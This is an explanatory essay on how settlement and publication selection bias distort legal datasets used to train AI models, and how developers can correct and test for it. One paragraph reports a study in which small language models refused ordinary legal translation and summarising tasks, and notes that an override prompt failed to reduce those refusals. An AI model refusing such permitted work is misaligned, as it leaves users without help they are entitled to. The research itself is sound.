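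Some datasets give the same label to claims that failed and claims that nobody made. Valvoda and colleagues describe a common setup for legal judgment prediction, in which the program marks each law on a list with a 1 if the court found a violation and a 0 if it didn't. In a slip-and-fall case, the shop would get a 0 for wage law even though no court had looked at its payroll. A model trained this way would treat conduct that nobody challenged as conduct that a court had approved. Valvoda and colleagues report that separating the two kinds of 0 significantly improved predictions.

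### Facts written after the decision

A close case is useful for training only if the text still shows that it was close. Judges describe the facts after they have decided who wins. Valvoda and colleagues argue that the description is therefore part of the judge's argument and makes the outcome artificially easy to predict. Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *The Law and NLP*. They reviewed 171 papers on language processing and law and found that judgment prediction was the most popular task, covered by a fifth of the papers.

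In a case about a spill that lay in a busy aisle for 18 minutes, a judge who finds for the customer may write that two employees walked past it and did nothing. A judge who finds for the owner may write that the spill happened during the busiest hour of the day and that staff had inspected the aisle shortly before. Both accounts are true, but each makes the case seem less close than it was.

Selection fills a corpus with close cases, which makes the law look more contested than it is. This kind of writing then makes each close case look clearer than it was. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A model could learn both that liability is a common problem for shops and that it is always easy to see who was at fault. The writing also weakens the classifier's advantage, since few written cases will seem to lie near the line even if most of the real ones did.

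One solution is to use documents that the parties filed before the decision. Mahari later did this in a study with Lera and colleagues. Other researchers tried it with the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, and their program performed worse with earlier documents than with the court's own summaries. Some of that drop may have another cause, because early documents can lack facts that come out later. In many courts, including the UK Employment Tribunal, researchers rarely get access to such documents.

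### What a model learned from employment tribunal decisions

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much a model gains from clues in a judge's account. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A single decision often covers several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the models received a few words naming it and a short summary of the case's facts, and predicted whether the worker won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

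Language models wrote the summaries and claim descriptions from the tribunal's decisions. The instructions for the summaries were meant to exclude any statement of the outcome. Two doctoral students in employment law checked the 1,128 claims set aside for testing, and in 289 of them (26%) at least one student found that the text still gave away the outcome. The students also predicted the outcomes from the same short texts, which let Watson and colleagues compare the models' scores with a human score.

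The best models scored higher than the students. However, all but one of the standard classifiers did better on the claims with giveaways than on the rest. The exception looked only at single words, so it couldn't recognise phrases like "was unfairly dismissed". This gap alone doesn't prove the models used the giveaways, since those claims may have been easier for other reasons.

Watson and colleagues therefore examined their best simple model, which based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. They asked a language model which of the phrases could reveal the outcome, and it picked 200, including "respondents failed to". The simple model gave these phrases unusually heavy weight. The researchers then removed the phrases at different stages, or removed everything else. The table gives the macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts the three outcomes equally, however common each one is.

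| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Simple model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Language model shown five solved examples | 54 |
| Doctoral students | about 51 |
| Language model shown no examples | 47 |

A model given only the 200 suspicious phrases beat the students, which is good evidence that a high score in judgment prediction need not reflect any understanding of how employers should behave. But removing the phrases lowered performance very little. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use such shortcuts when they are available but can still draw on other useful information without them, so researchers should keep using tribunal decisions but check them for phrases that give away the outcome.

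That conclusion depends on the list of phrases, which is not very reliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model that made the list agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. If the list missed many giveaways, the retrained model may have used those instead. The list also seems to include phrases that aren't giveaways, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. That phrase may predict a win only because wage claims often succeed, which would be a reasonable thing for a model to learn.

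The models had also learned from about 32,000 labelled claims how often each kind of claim succeeds before this tribunal, while the students would have had to guess, so the students' low score reflects less badly on them than it seems to.

Watson and colleagues labelled claims that the worker settled or withdrew as losses for the worker. An employer who treated someone badly and paid to end the case is therefore recorded as having won. A model trained on these labels could learn that the employer's conduct was acceptable, however well the researchers had cleaned the text.

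The tribunal's models at least relied on phrases with some connection to the case. An earlier study, *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), examined Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text. It found that the text that most influenced the model's predictions was mainly punctuation and function words such as "of", and that many predictions rested on less than 5% of the text. *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) surveys several kinds of bias in case law and their possible effects on generative models. Watson and colleagues cite Sargeant and Magnusson's work as evidence that information from after the decision has leaked into many prediction studies.

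### What is shown and what is conjectured

These experiments show that models can learn a judge's phrasing and treat it as fact about the dispute. They don't show how selection through settlement and publication affects what a model learns, because none of the researchers varied which disputes the model saw. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the usual mix of cases and one on a representative mix, and ask both about the same conduct.

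The shop example suggests that a model might treat ordinary conduct as legally risky, and that it might treat settled norms as contested. The first error is more plausible because of the warning-sign problem. A user who gives few details resembles the owner who mentioned only the sign, and a model that fills in the missing details from litigated cases will overestimate the risk. There is a stronger argument against the second, since judges often write that a rule is well settled, and a language model can learn from that statement even if the case itself was hard.

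Some models are too cautious about law, but that is not evidence for the first conjecture. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested small language models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. The models refused more often when the prompt described a legal setting, even though the tasks were ones like translating and summarising text. A prompt designed to override refusals did not reduce them, and for some models it increased them. Developers train models to refuse some requests about crime, which is a likelier explanation for these refusals than the mix of cases in the training data.

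Even the direction of the error is uncertain. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) is a theoretical study of models trained on cases that a biased decision-maker selected. It finds that whether a model inherits the bias depends on the form of the bias and on how the model learns, and that in some situations the model reverses it.

This could happen in a version of the shop example where lawyers sue supermarkets on weaker evidence than they would need against a corner shop, because supermarkets can pay. Supermarkets will then win a larger share of their decided cases. If the opinions don't reveal how strong the evidence looked at the start, a model will infer that supermarkets are more careful than corner shops. Too many lawsuits against supermarkets would therefore lead the model to overestimate how careful they are.

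### Statutes, guidance and everyday text

Language models are also trained on statutes, official guidance and a lot of everyday writing, which could supply what court opinions leave out. A statute can state a standard directly, such as a speed limit of 30 mph. Guidance for shopkeepers may recommend how often to check the floor, and stories and forum posts mention many trips to shops where nobody falls. If opinions are a small part of a model's training data, there is little reason to expect it to adopt their 41% as its estimate of how often owners are at fault.

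This reply is good for subjects that detailed rules cover but weaker for negligence, where courts work out case by case what "reasonable care" means. It also depends on developers not giving the opinions extra weight. Kolt and colleagues suggest repeating the opinions in pretraining and letting a system search them, and both would give them extra weight.

There is some evidence that reading a lot of everyday text does not make a model a reliable guide to ordinary judgement. American judges often interpret a law by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand its words, and some have consulted language models for the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this practice and found that the models' answers were not robust and correlated at best moderately with those of ordinary people. This result bears on the reply only indirectly, because knowing what people mean by a word is different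 from knowing how they behave.

Reading the statute may not be enough either. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI products on Indian contract law and found that they sometimes applied rules that had been amended. The rate of errors made with high confidence was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. They suggest that the models had learned too much from old precedents, which they call "precedent overfitting". This is a hypothesis, and textbooks and websites that describe the old rule could have had the same effect. The large differences between products suggest that the problem is avoidable.

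A more direct test gives a model the written rule and past cases together. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, asked language models to decide requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments. Each model received a policy, such as the refund rules of the online game shop Steam, along with a request, three past cases and instructions to decide by applying the written criteria. The researchers chose 65 close calls, which were requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some attempts and refused in others.

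In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. He had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed a refund only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek refused in all six attempts when the three past cases ended in refusals. When the researchers changed those three decisions to approvals and changed nothing else, it approved in all six. Across the 65 requests, the same change raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 33 for a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

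The recorded outcomes therefore swayed close decisions even though the rule was visible. If a system searches a database of opinions that lacks half of the owners' victories, it will retrieve too many defeats and be more likely to tell an owner in a close case that she is liable.

The effect was much weaker for requests that were not close calls. Changing the recorded decisions moved their approval by only 4 points, which narrowly missed the researchers' standard for significance. Part of the difference comes from the design, because the past cases in this test were variants of some other request under the same policy, and past cases of that kind moved even the close calls by only about 12 points. Still, the result gives some support to the reply about statutes, because past decisions seem to matter less when a written rule gives a clear answer, as it does for most routine conduct.

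Yao and colleagues also hid the recorded decisions and varied only the facts of the past cases. DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal, and Luna 21 points less often. Perhaps three hours of play looks excessive next to three customers who played for one hour. Human reviewers had independently judged some of the requests, and the effect on DeepSeek was about as large for those they would approve as for those they would refuse, so DeepSeek wasn't simply correcting mistakes.

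Selection on the facts was harmless for the boundary classifier, but these results suggest that it may not be for a language model that looks up cases. If a search returns three cases in which the owner checked the floor every five minutes, an owner who checks every 20 minutes may seem careless by comparison, even though the law hasn't changed.

But the comparison does not clearly predict over-warning. Most cases in a database of court decisions are close, and a plainly careful owner should look good beside them. Yao and colleagues found that past cases deserving refusal raised approval by about 7 points compared with a search that returned nothing, though the difference could be due to chance. They tested short consumer requests with the past cases in the prompt, and a model trained on long judicial opinions might respond differently.

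## Correcting the sample and testing the result

A developer can partly correct for selection effects in a corpus in six steps: deciding which population the corpus should represent, recording where its cases came from, estimating their inclusion probabilities, adjusting for those probabilities, adding material on missing disputes, and testing the model on cases that the courts did not choose. These steps cannot fix a rule that a court made from unrepresentative cases.

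### Choosing a target and recording the source

The shop example has so far used 10,000 falls as its population. That suits an insurer who wants to know how often a fall is the owner's fault, but it is less suitable for a model that advises owners, who will also ask about spills that have hurt nobody. The developer should therefore write down whether the target population is falls, spills or the questions that users ask, and which place, period and version of the law it covers.

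The record of the corpus should list the courts and years it covers, the publication rules in force, the database that supplied the text, and anything the developer filtered out. It should also say how the labels treat settled, withdrawn and defaulted cases. Naming the database matters because Reinert found that commercial databases over-represent some districts and types of case.

Recording the date of each case lets a developer test whether changes in publication rules affect the results. In China, a rule requiring courts to put most of their judgments online took effect on 1 January 2014. Publication was more restricted and less consistent before then, so *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests language models for unfairness in judging, repeats its analysis without the cases filed before that date.

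### Weighting the 290 cases

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each case by 1/π, where π is the probability that the case entered the sample. A close incident had a one-in-five chance of a decision, so each decided close case counts as five incidents. Each decided clear case counts as a hundred, because a clear incident had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a decision.

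| Kind of incident | Decided cases | Inclusion probability | Weight | Incidents restored | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly careful | 70 | 1% | 100 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Close | 200 | 20% | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Clearly careless | 20 | 1% | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 290 | | | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) |

The weights restore the original population, and the liability rate falls from 41% to the true 25%. To apply the same correction when training a model, the developer multiplies the model's error on each case by that case's weight. A mistake about a clearly careful owner then counts 20 times as much as a mistake about a close case.

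Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few cases represent thousands of incidents. The 25% estimate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with five for a random sample of 290 incidents. For the same reason, a developer who only wants to find the decision standard should usually leave the cases unweighted if selection depended on the facts. Weighting would reduce the influence of the close cases.

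The estimate also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the developer thinks courts decide 10% of close incidents when they actually decide 20%. The 200 close cases then stand for 2,000 incidents instead of 1,000, and the estimated liability rate is 27%. If the developer instead thinks courts decide 0.5% of clearly careless incidents when they decide 1%, the 20 careless cases stand for 4,000 incidents instead of 2,000, and the estimate rises to 37.5%. Both errors halve a probability, but the second distorts the estimate far more because it adds 2,000 incidents in which every owner is liable, while the first adds 1,000 in which only half are.

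Small probabilities are hard to estimate. If a developer traced 1,000 clearly careless incidents and found that ten had ended in a decision, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. An inclusion probability is also the product of the probabilities at several stages. If half of the customers hurt by careless owners make a claim, a tenth of those sue, and courts decide a fifth of the suits, the result is 1%. A developer who thought only a quarter make a claim would get 0.5%, which leads to the 37.5% estimate. Matching dockets to the corpus measures only the stages after filing. For the earlier stages, the developer needs counts from outside the courts, such as shops' accident books or hospital records.

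When many characteristics affect whether a case enters the sample, the developer can train a classifier to predict inclusion. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) does this for patients and finds that the estimate of a model's error in the wider population improves when the data include more of the variables that drive selection. In litigation, some of the most important variables, such as how convincing a witness seemed, never appear in the case file.

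The classifier should not rely on the text of the opinions either, because judges write them after they know the outcome. Soh (2021), in *Causal Inference with Legal Texts*, warns that using this text to decide which cases are comparable may introduce new bias, and suggests using both sides' briefs or a lower court's judgment instead. He tried this with 7,046 petitions asking the United States Supreme Court to hear a case, and his estimates still varied with the method he used to turn the text into numbers. A developer should therefore try several methods and report how much the estimates differ.

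*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the data give a single answer. The first is that cases with the same recorded facts have the same chance of inclusion whatever their outcome. The manager's email from the first section breaks this condition, because the lawyers saw it and the corpus doesn't mention it. The publisher who prints only half of the findings of no liability also breaks it, but the developer can correct for this by giving each one printed double weight, since the dockets show who won. The second condition, strict overlap, is that every kind of case has a chance of inclusion above some minimum.

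### Disputes that never reach a court

Weighting cannot recover a kind of dispute that courts never decide. Suppose another 2,000 falls happened in membership stores whose customers had agreed to arbitration. The corpus contains none of them, so there is nothing to weight, and the weighted total stays at 10,000 when the true total is 12,000. A researcher could not detect the difference from the corpus alone.

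If the developer learns about the 2,000 falls from another source, the liability rate for all 12,000 must lie between 20.8%, if no membership store was liable, and 37.5%, if every one was. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) works out such intervals when some kinds of case have no chance of being observed. To narrow the interval, the developer has to assume something about the missing stores, for example that they look after their floors about as well as other shops do, because collecting more court decisions would not help.

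### What each assumption buys

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades working out what incomplete data can show before anyone makes strong assumptions about the missing part. In the first section's notation, with the 290 decided cases as the corpus, the liability rate is

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) × P(S = 1) + P(Y = 1 | S = 0) × P(S = 0).

The first product is the 120 findings of liability divided by 10,000 incidents, or 1.2%. In the second product, P(S = 0) is 97.1%, but the liability rate among the 9,710 undecided incidents could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate therefore lies between 1.2% and 98.3%, a range whose width equals the share of incidents without a decision. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, stresses that a larger sample does not narrow such a range, because it adds missing outcomes as well as observed ones.

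*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions gradually and reporting how much each one shrinks the range. In the table, each of the last four rows adds one assumption to the second row.

| What the developer assumes | Liability rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the undecided incidents | 1.2% to 98.3% |
| Experts can classify the clear incidents correctly | 21% to 29% |
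| Undecided close claims are, on average, at least as strong as decided ones | 25% to 29% |
| Close disputes are the same in another county, which decides half of them | 22.5% to 27.5% |
| The outcome changes a close dispute's chance of a decision by at most a factor of two | 23.3% to 26.7% |
| The outcome makes no difference to that chance | 25% |

Most of the improvement comes from the experts. If they can recognise the 6,930 clearly careful owners and 1,980 clearly careless ones in the undecided incidents, only the 800 undecided close incidents remain unknown.

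The next assumption is that at least half of the undecided close claims would succeed, as half of the decided ones did. This fits the malpractice evidence, in which stronger claims were more likely to settle. Under this assumption, the overall rate is at least 25%.

The comparison between counties relies on what economists call an exclusion restriction. The developer needs something that changes how many disputes reach a decision without changing the disputes themselves, such as cheaper trials. In the original county, courts decide 20% of close disputes and find liability in half of those, so the liability rate among all close disputes could be anything from 10% to 90%. Suppose courts in the other county decide 50% of close disputes and also find liability in half of those, which gives a range of 25% to 75%. If the true rate is the same in both counties, it must lie in both ranges, so the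 narrower range applies to both.

The factor of two in the next row limits r(x) to between 0.5 and 2. The last row sets r(x) to 1, which statisticians call the missing-at-random assumption. The weights in the previous table rely on the same assumption, and it gives the right answer here only because the example was built that way. Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. It is especially doubtful for a real corpus, because lawyers decide whether to settle a case partly by how strong it is. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, and the most precise row of the table rests on the strongest assumption.

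Many researchers dislike ranges. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers but gave them up because they were often too conservative. The range in the first row of the table has this problem, since 1.2% to 98.3% is too wide to be much use. But the range in the second row is narrow enough to rule out the uncorrected 41%, and it depends on a claim that the developer can check by having two groups of experts classify the same incidents. If the model needs a single number, the developer can use the midpoint of that second range, 25%, which can be wrong by at most four points.

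A developer can also narrow the range by paying for more labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. Each undecided incident here widens the range by the same hundredth of a percentage point, so the developer should start with the clear ones, which experts can label quickly. Labeling a random sample of the undecided incidents would cost even less. With 300 of them, experts could estimate the overall liability rate to within about five percentage points, without assuming anything about why disputes settle. But the developer would need a list of incidents to sample from. Shops and insurers keep records of falls, but nobody records harms that the victims never noticed.

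### Modelling the decision to settle

James Heckman's correction, published in 1979, allows for unrecorded influences that affect both whether a case goes to trial and how it ends. It is easiest to explain for amounts of money. Let v be the damages in a dispute, and let x stand for the recorded facts that affect them, such as the injury and the customer's wage. Then

v = βx + u,

where u covers everything unrecorded. A dispute goes to trial if γz + e is above zero, where z stands for recorded facts that affect settlement and e again covers the rest. If u and e are correlated, the disputes that reach trial have unusually high or low damages even for their recorded facts. Heckman showed that when u and e follow a joint normal distribution, with the standard deviation of e set to 1, the average damages among tried cases are

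βx + kλ, with λ = φ(γz)/Φ(γz).

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, so Φ(γz) is the chance of a trial. The number k measures how strongly the unrecorded influences move together. The value of λ is zero if every dispute goes to trial, 0.80 if half do and 1.75 if a tenth do. The analyst first estimates γ from tried and settled disputes together, then calculates λ for each tried case and includes it in the regression for damages.

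Suppose two counties have the same kinds of falls and injuries. In one, half of the disputes go to trial and the average award is $38,000. In the other, a tenth go to trial and the average is $47,500. Since only the trial rate differs, the extra $9,500 must come from selection, which makes k about $9,900. Subtracting 0.80 times k from $38,000 gives about $30,000, the average if every dispute had gone to trial.

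Neither county tries all its disputes, so the $30,000 is an extrapolation, and the normal curve determines how far to extrapolate. The calculation would also be wrong if juries in the second county were more generous, because it would attribute their higher awards to selection. The method therefore needs at least one variable that affects whether disputes settle but not the damages. It also needs information about settled disputes. *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations* (Hylton and Kim, 2023) notes that this information is rare outside a few fields. Medical malpractice is one of them, because insurers keep records of the claims they settle.

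Hylton and Kim published a method in the *Review of Law and Economics* that uses only appeal opinions. They start from a version of the Landes-Posner-Gould condition that ignores settlement costs. With p and d again as the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, the parties litigate the appeal only if the damages exceed

(the two sides' combined costs) / (p − d).

With combined costs of $20,000 and a disagreement of 25 percentage points, this threshold is $80,000. Smaller disputes settle and never appear in the opinions. The researchers cannot observe the threshold, so they estimate it using proxies for costs and disagreement. The proxies for costs are the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion. The proxies for disagreement are whether the defendant was accused of its own fault or someone else's, whether the defence blamed the victim, and who won at trial. The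 method then chooses the values of β that make the observed awards most probable, given that each one had to exceed its threshold.

A test of the correction used 136 appeal decisions about wrongful deaths in Louisiana between 1901 and 1950. In an ordinary regression that controlled for wages, occupation and family circumstances, the families of white victims received $4,006 more than the families of black victims. With the correction, the gap grew to $6,152, compared with an average award of $6,872. Selection could well have hidden part of the gap. If courts awarded less for the death of a black victim, more of those disputes would have fallen below the threshold for an appeal, and those that were appealed would have had unusually large awards. A model trained on the opinions alone would then underestimate how much these courts discriminated. The corrected figure describes the courts' behavior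 more accurately, but it gives an AI system no reason to imitate that behavior.

The method makes strong assumptions. Errors must be normally distributed, and parties must fail to settle because both are optimistic, not because one knows more. The parties must also consider only the current stage, ignoring a possible appeal when they decide whether to settle before trial. In earlier simulations, estimates of the threshold could be unreliable even when the damages estimates were sound, so the results cannot show which disputes settled. The method also treats the final award as the amount the parties were fighting over, yet the sample includes at least one award of zero, which could not have exceeded any positive threshold. Hylton and Kim describe the exercise as largely a proof of concept.

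Both corrections estimate a few numbers, such as an average award or the effect of race on it, but don't produce a trained language model. A developer can use these estimates to check whether selection is distorting something important, and then compare the model's answers with the corrected figures.

### Finding routine cases

Weighting makes existing cases count for more, but the model still has only 20 clearly careless owners to learn from. To give it more variety, the developer has to look beyond published opinions. Each source in the table fills a gap but has selection effects of its own.

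| Source | What it adds | Selection it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court dockets | Settled, dismissed and defaulted cases, with documents written before the outcome | Only disputes that somebody filed |
| Insurance claim files | Claims that settled without a lawsuit | Only insured defendants, and only people who made a claim |
| Jury instructions | Short statements of settled rules | Only questions that juries decide, without facts or frequencies |
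| Agency guidance | Descriptions of good everyday practice | Only activities that an agency regulates |
| Expert-written scenarios | Any conduct, including conduct that harms nobody | The writers' idea of what is typical, and their habits of phrasing |

Dockets are the closest substitute for opinions. Lera and colleagues had a language model summarise each of 835,190 filings and orders in at most 500 characters and answer a fixed set of questions about it. It is therefore now practical to turn a large docket collection into usable descriptions. Their sample still leaves out disputes resolved before filing and cases that had not yet ended.

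Insurance files include disputes that never reach court, but a payment is not a finding of fault. An insurer may pay $3,000 on a weak claim because defending it would cost $15,000. If the developer labelled every paid claim as a case of liability, the model would learn to classify many careful owners as careless. An expert would have to read the file and judge the conduct separately from the payment.

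Jury instructions and agency guidance contain rules instead of cases. A model can learn from the instructions what jurors have to decide, and the developer can also give them to the experts who label scenarios, so that everyone applies the same standard. Guidance describes what careful shops do, but it often recommends more than the law requires. A model that treated a recommended inspection every 15 minutes as a legal duty would overstate the shop's duty, as would a model trained on too many liability findings.

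Expert-written scenarios are the only source in the table that can cover spills that hurt nobody, because experts can write about anything. Chinese criminal law offers a test of how well invented cases can fill a gap. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Guilt* that the standard public datasets contain only guilty verdicts, so models trained on them assign a charge to every defendant. Reweighting could not correct this, because the datasets contain no acquittals to count more heavily.

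Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite half of the cases so that the defendant was innocent. For example, one illegal logging charge requires at least 10 cubic metres of felled timber, so the model changed the amount to 3. In other cases, it made the defendant act in self-defence or made him too young to be responsible. Five legal annotators checked random samples over five rounds and corrected mistakes, such as a rewritten case that called a fracture a minor injury. The best existing legal models scored below 0.3 out of 1 on the new dataset, and training on it improved predictions considerably, especially for innocent defendants. But because the designers chose to make half of the defendants innocent, a model could learn from the dataset what makes a defendant innocent but not how often defendants are innocent in practice.

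A developer who uses a program to pick routine cases from a large collection should also check what the program rejects. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, used a language model to find passages in which judges applied an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Three legal experts then read 100 passages that the model had rejected and found no examples, so probably fewer than 3% of the rejected passages were wrongly rejected. The same check would show whether a search for routine fall cases has been rejecting the least dramatic ones.

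### Testing on cases the courts did not choose

Tests in other fields have had the same problem. Lenders see repayments only from the applicants they approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misled researchers about how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants. In medicine, the problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it back to a 1983 study of diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirm in only some patients.

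Two invented models show how much a test on decided cases can hide.

| Accuracy on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly careful owners | 70% | 99% |
| Close cases | 75% | 65% |
| Clearly careless owners | 95% | 95% |
| The 290 decided cases | 75% | 75% |
| All 10,000 incidents | 76% | 95% |

The models tie on the decided cases because two-thirds of those are close. In the population, model A wrongly labels 2,100 careful owners as at fault, while model B mislabels only 70. A developer who tested only on decided cases would have no reason to prefer B.

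A better test has separate groups of routine, close and clearly wrongful scenarios. Experts should label the routine and clearly wrongful ones from the facts alone, without knowing whether any similar case went to court. If a model raises no false alarms on 300 routine scenarios, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. The scenarios need to cover different hazards, shops and customers, because 300 versions of the same wet aisle would provide little more evidence than one version.

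Scenarios in the close group may have no correct answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of earlier treatment decisions. It scores the certain cases in the usual way and compares the model with experts' guesses for the uncertain ones. A developer could similarly ask ten lawyers about each close scenario and record how many would find liability. Real decided cases are also useful if the model sees only documents from before the decision and selection depended on the facts.

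Law professors on the expert panel learned the subject from published opinions, so they too may think a duty is more doubtful than it is. The panel should also include people who see ordinary disputes, such as trial judges, insurance adjusters and lawyers who settle most of their cases. If these people disagree with the professors about the routine scenarios, the developer has found a problem with the labels before testing any model.

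The test needs false-alarm, miss and calibration scores for each group where they apply. A false alarm is a finding of liability where the experts see none, and a miss is a failure to find liability where they see it clearly. Calibration can reveal errors that the other two scores don't detect. Suppose a model gives every clearly careful owner a 15% chance of being liable and is right on average about everyone else. It raises no false alarms, because 15% is below half. But its average estimate across the 10,000 incidents is 35.5% instead of 25%, and thousands of careful owners would receive estimates implying that they face a real risk.

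Each scenario should also come in a short version with the kind of detail a user would supply. In the shop example, an owner who mentions only a warning sign has a 7% chance of being liable, and a good model should give a figure near that or ask for more facts. The developer has to calculate the 7% from the weighted cases or from incident records, because experts cannot work it out from the short version alone.

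Changing one fact at a time shows whether the model responds to the facts that matter. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases in which a single change decides whether the facts support the charge. They report both how often a model finds an unsupported charge established and how often it rejects a supported one. A model that simply acquitted more people would lower the first error rate and raise the second.

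Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on these pairs scored about 99 out of 100 on new pairs. Wang and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on cases from two other collections, with different amounts of evidence removed. The models still found the charge established in 94% to 97% of the cases where the remaining facts could not support it. Some of those cases contained only the accusation. The researchers suspect the models had learned features of how the pairs were written. A developer who trains on expert-written scenarios should therefore test on scenarios from different writers, built in a different way.

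### Signs of failure

The pattern of errors across the groups can help a developer find the cause.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| False alarms only when the scenario is short | The model fills in missing details from litigated cases |
| False alarms even when the scenario gives every fact | The corpus leaves out defendants' victories, or guidance has passed for law |
| Misses in clearly wrongful scenarios | Strong claims settled, often confidentially |
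| Correct ranking, but every probability too high or too low | Selection on the outcome that is equally strong for all facts |
| Probabilities near 50% for routine conduct | Too few clear cases in the corpus |
| High scores on opinions, low scores on documents from before the decision | The judge's wording gave away the outcome |
| High scores on paired scenarios, low scores when evidence is missing | The model learned how the writers build scenarios |
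| Errors concentrated in one region or type of party | Courts or publishers leave out most of those disputes |
| A large change when one inclusion probability changes slightly | A few cases carry most of the weight |

The table lists possible causes, and one sign can have several. For example, misses in clearly wrongful scenarios could also come from a corpus full of dismissals. To tell the causes apart, the developer can change one thing and run the test again. If adding 500 settled claims to the training data removes the misses, the lack of settled claims was probably the cause. If it makes no difference, the developer should look at the dismissals next.

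Some errors are also easier to correct than others. If the odds are off by the same factor in every prediction, the developer can divide them by r(x) without retraining the model. Errors concentrated in one type of party usually require new material, because the corpus may have no cases involving such parties to weight.

A developer could reduce false alarms by making the model less willing to find liability in general, but this can also reverse correct findings. Wang and colleagues compared a uniform shift towards rejecting charges with an edit designed to leave supported charges alone, setting the shift so that both corrected the same share of false findings of guilt. The uniform shift reversed 17.5% of the correct findings of guilt in one model and 24.3% in another, compared with 8.5% and 7.1% for the targeted edit. In the shop example, a uniform shift would protect careful owners partly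 by excusing careless ones, so the developer should repeat the test on all three groups after every correction.
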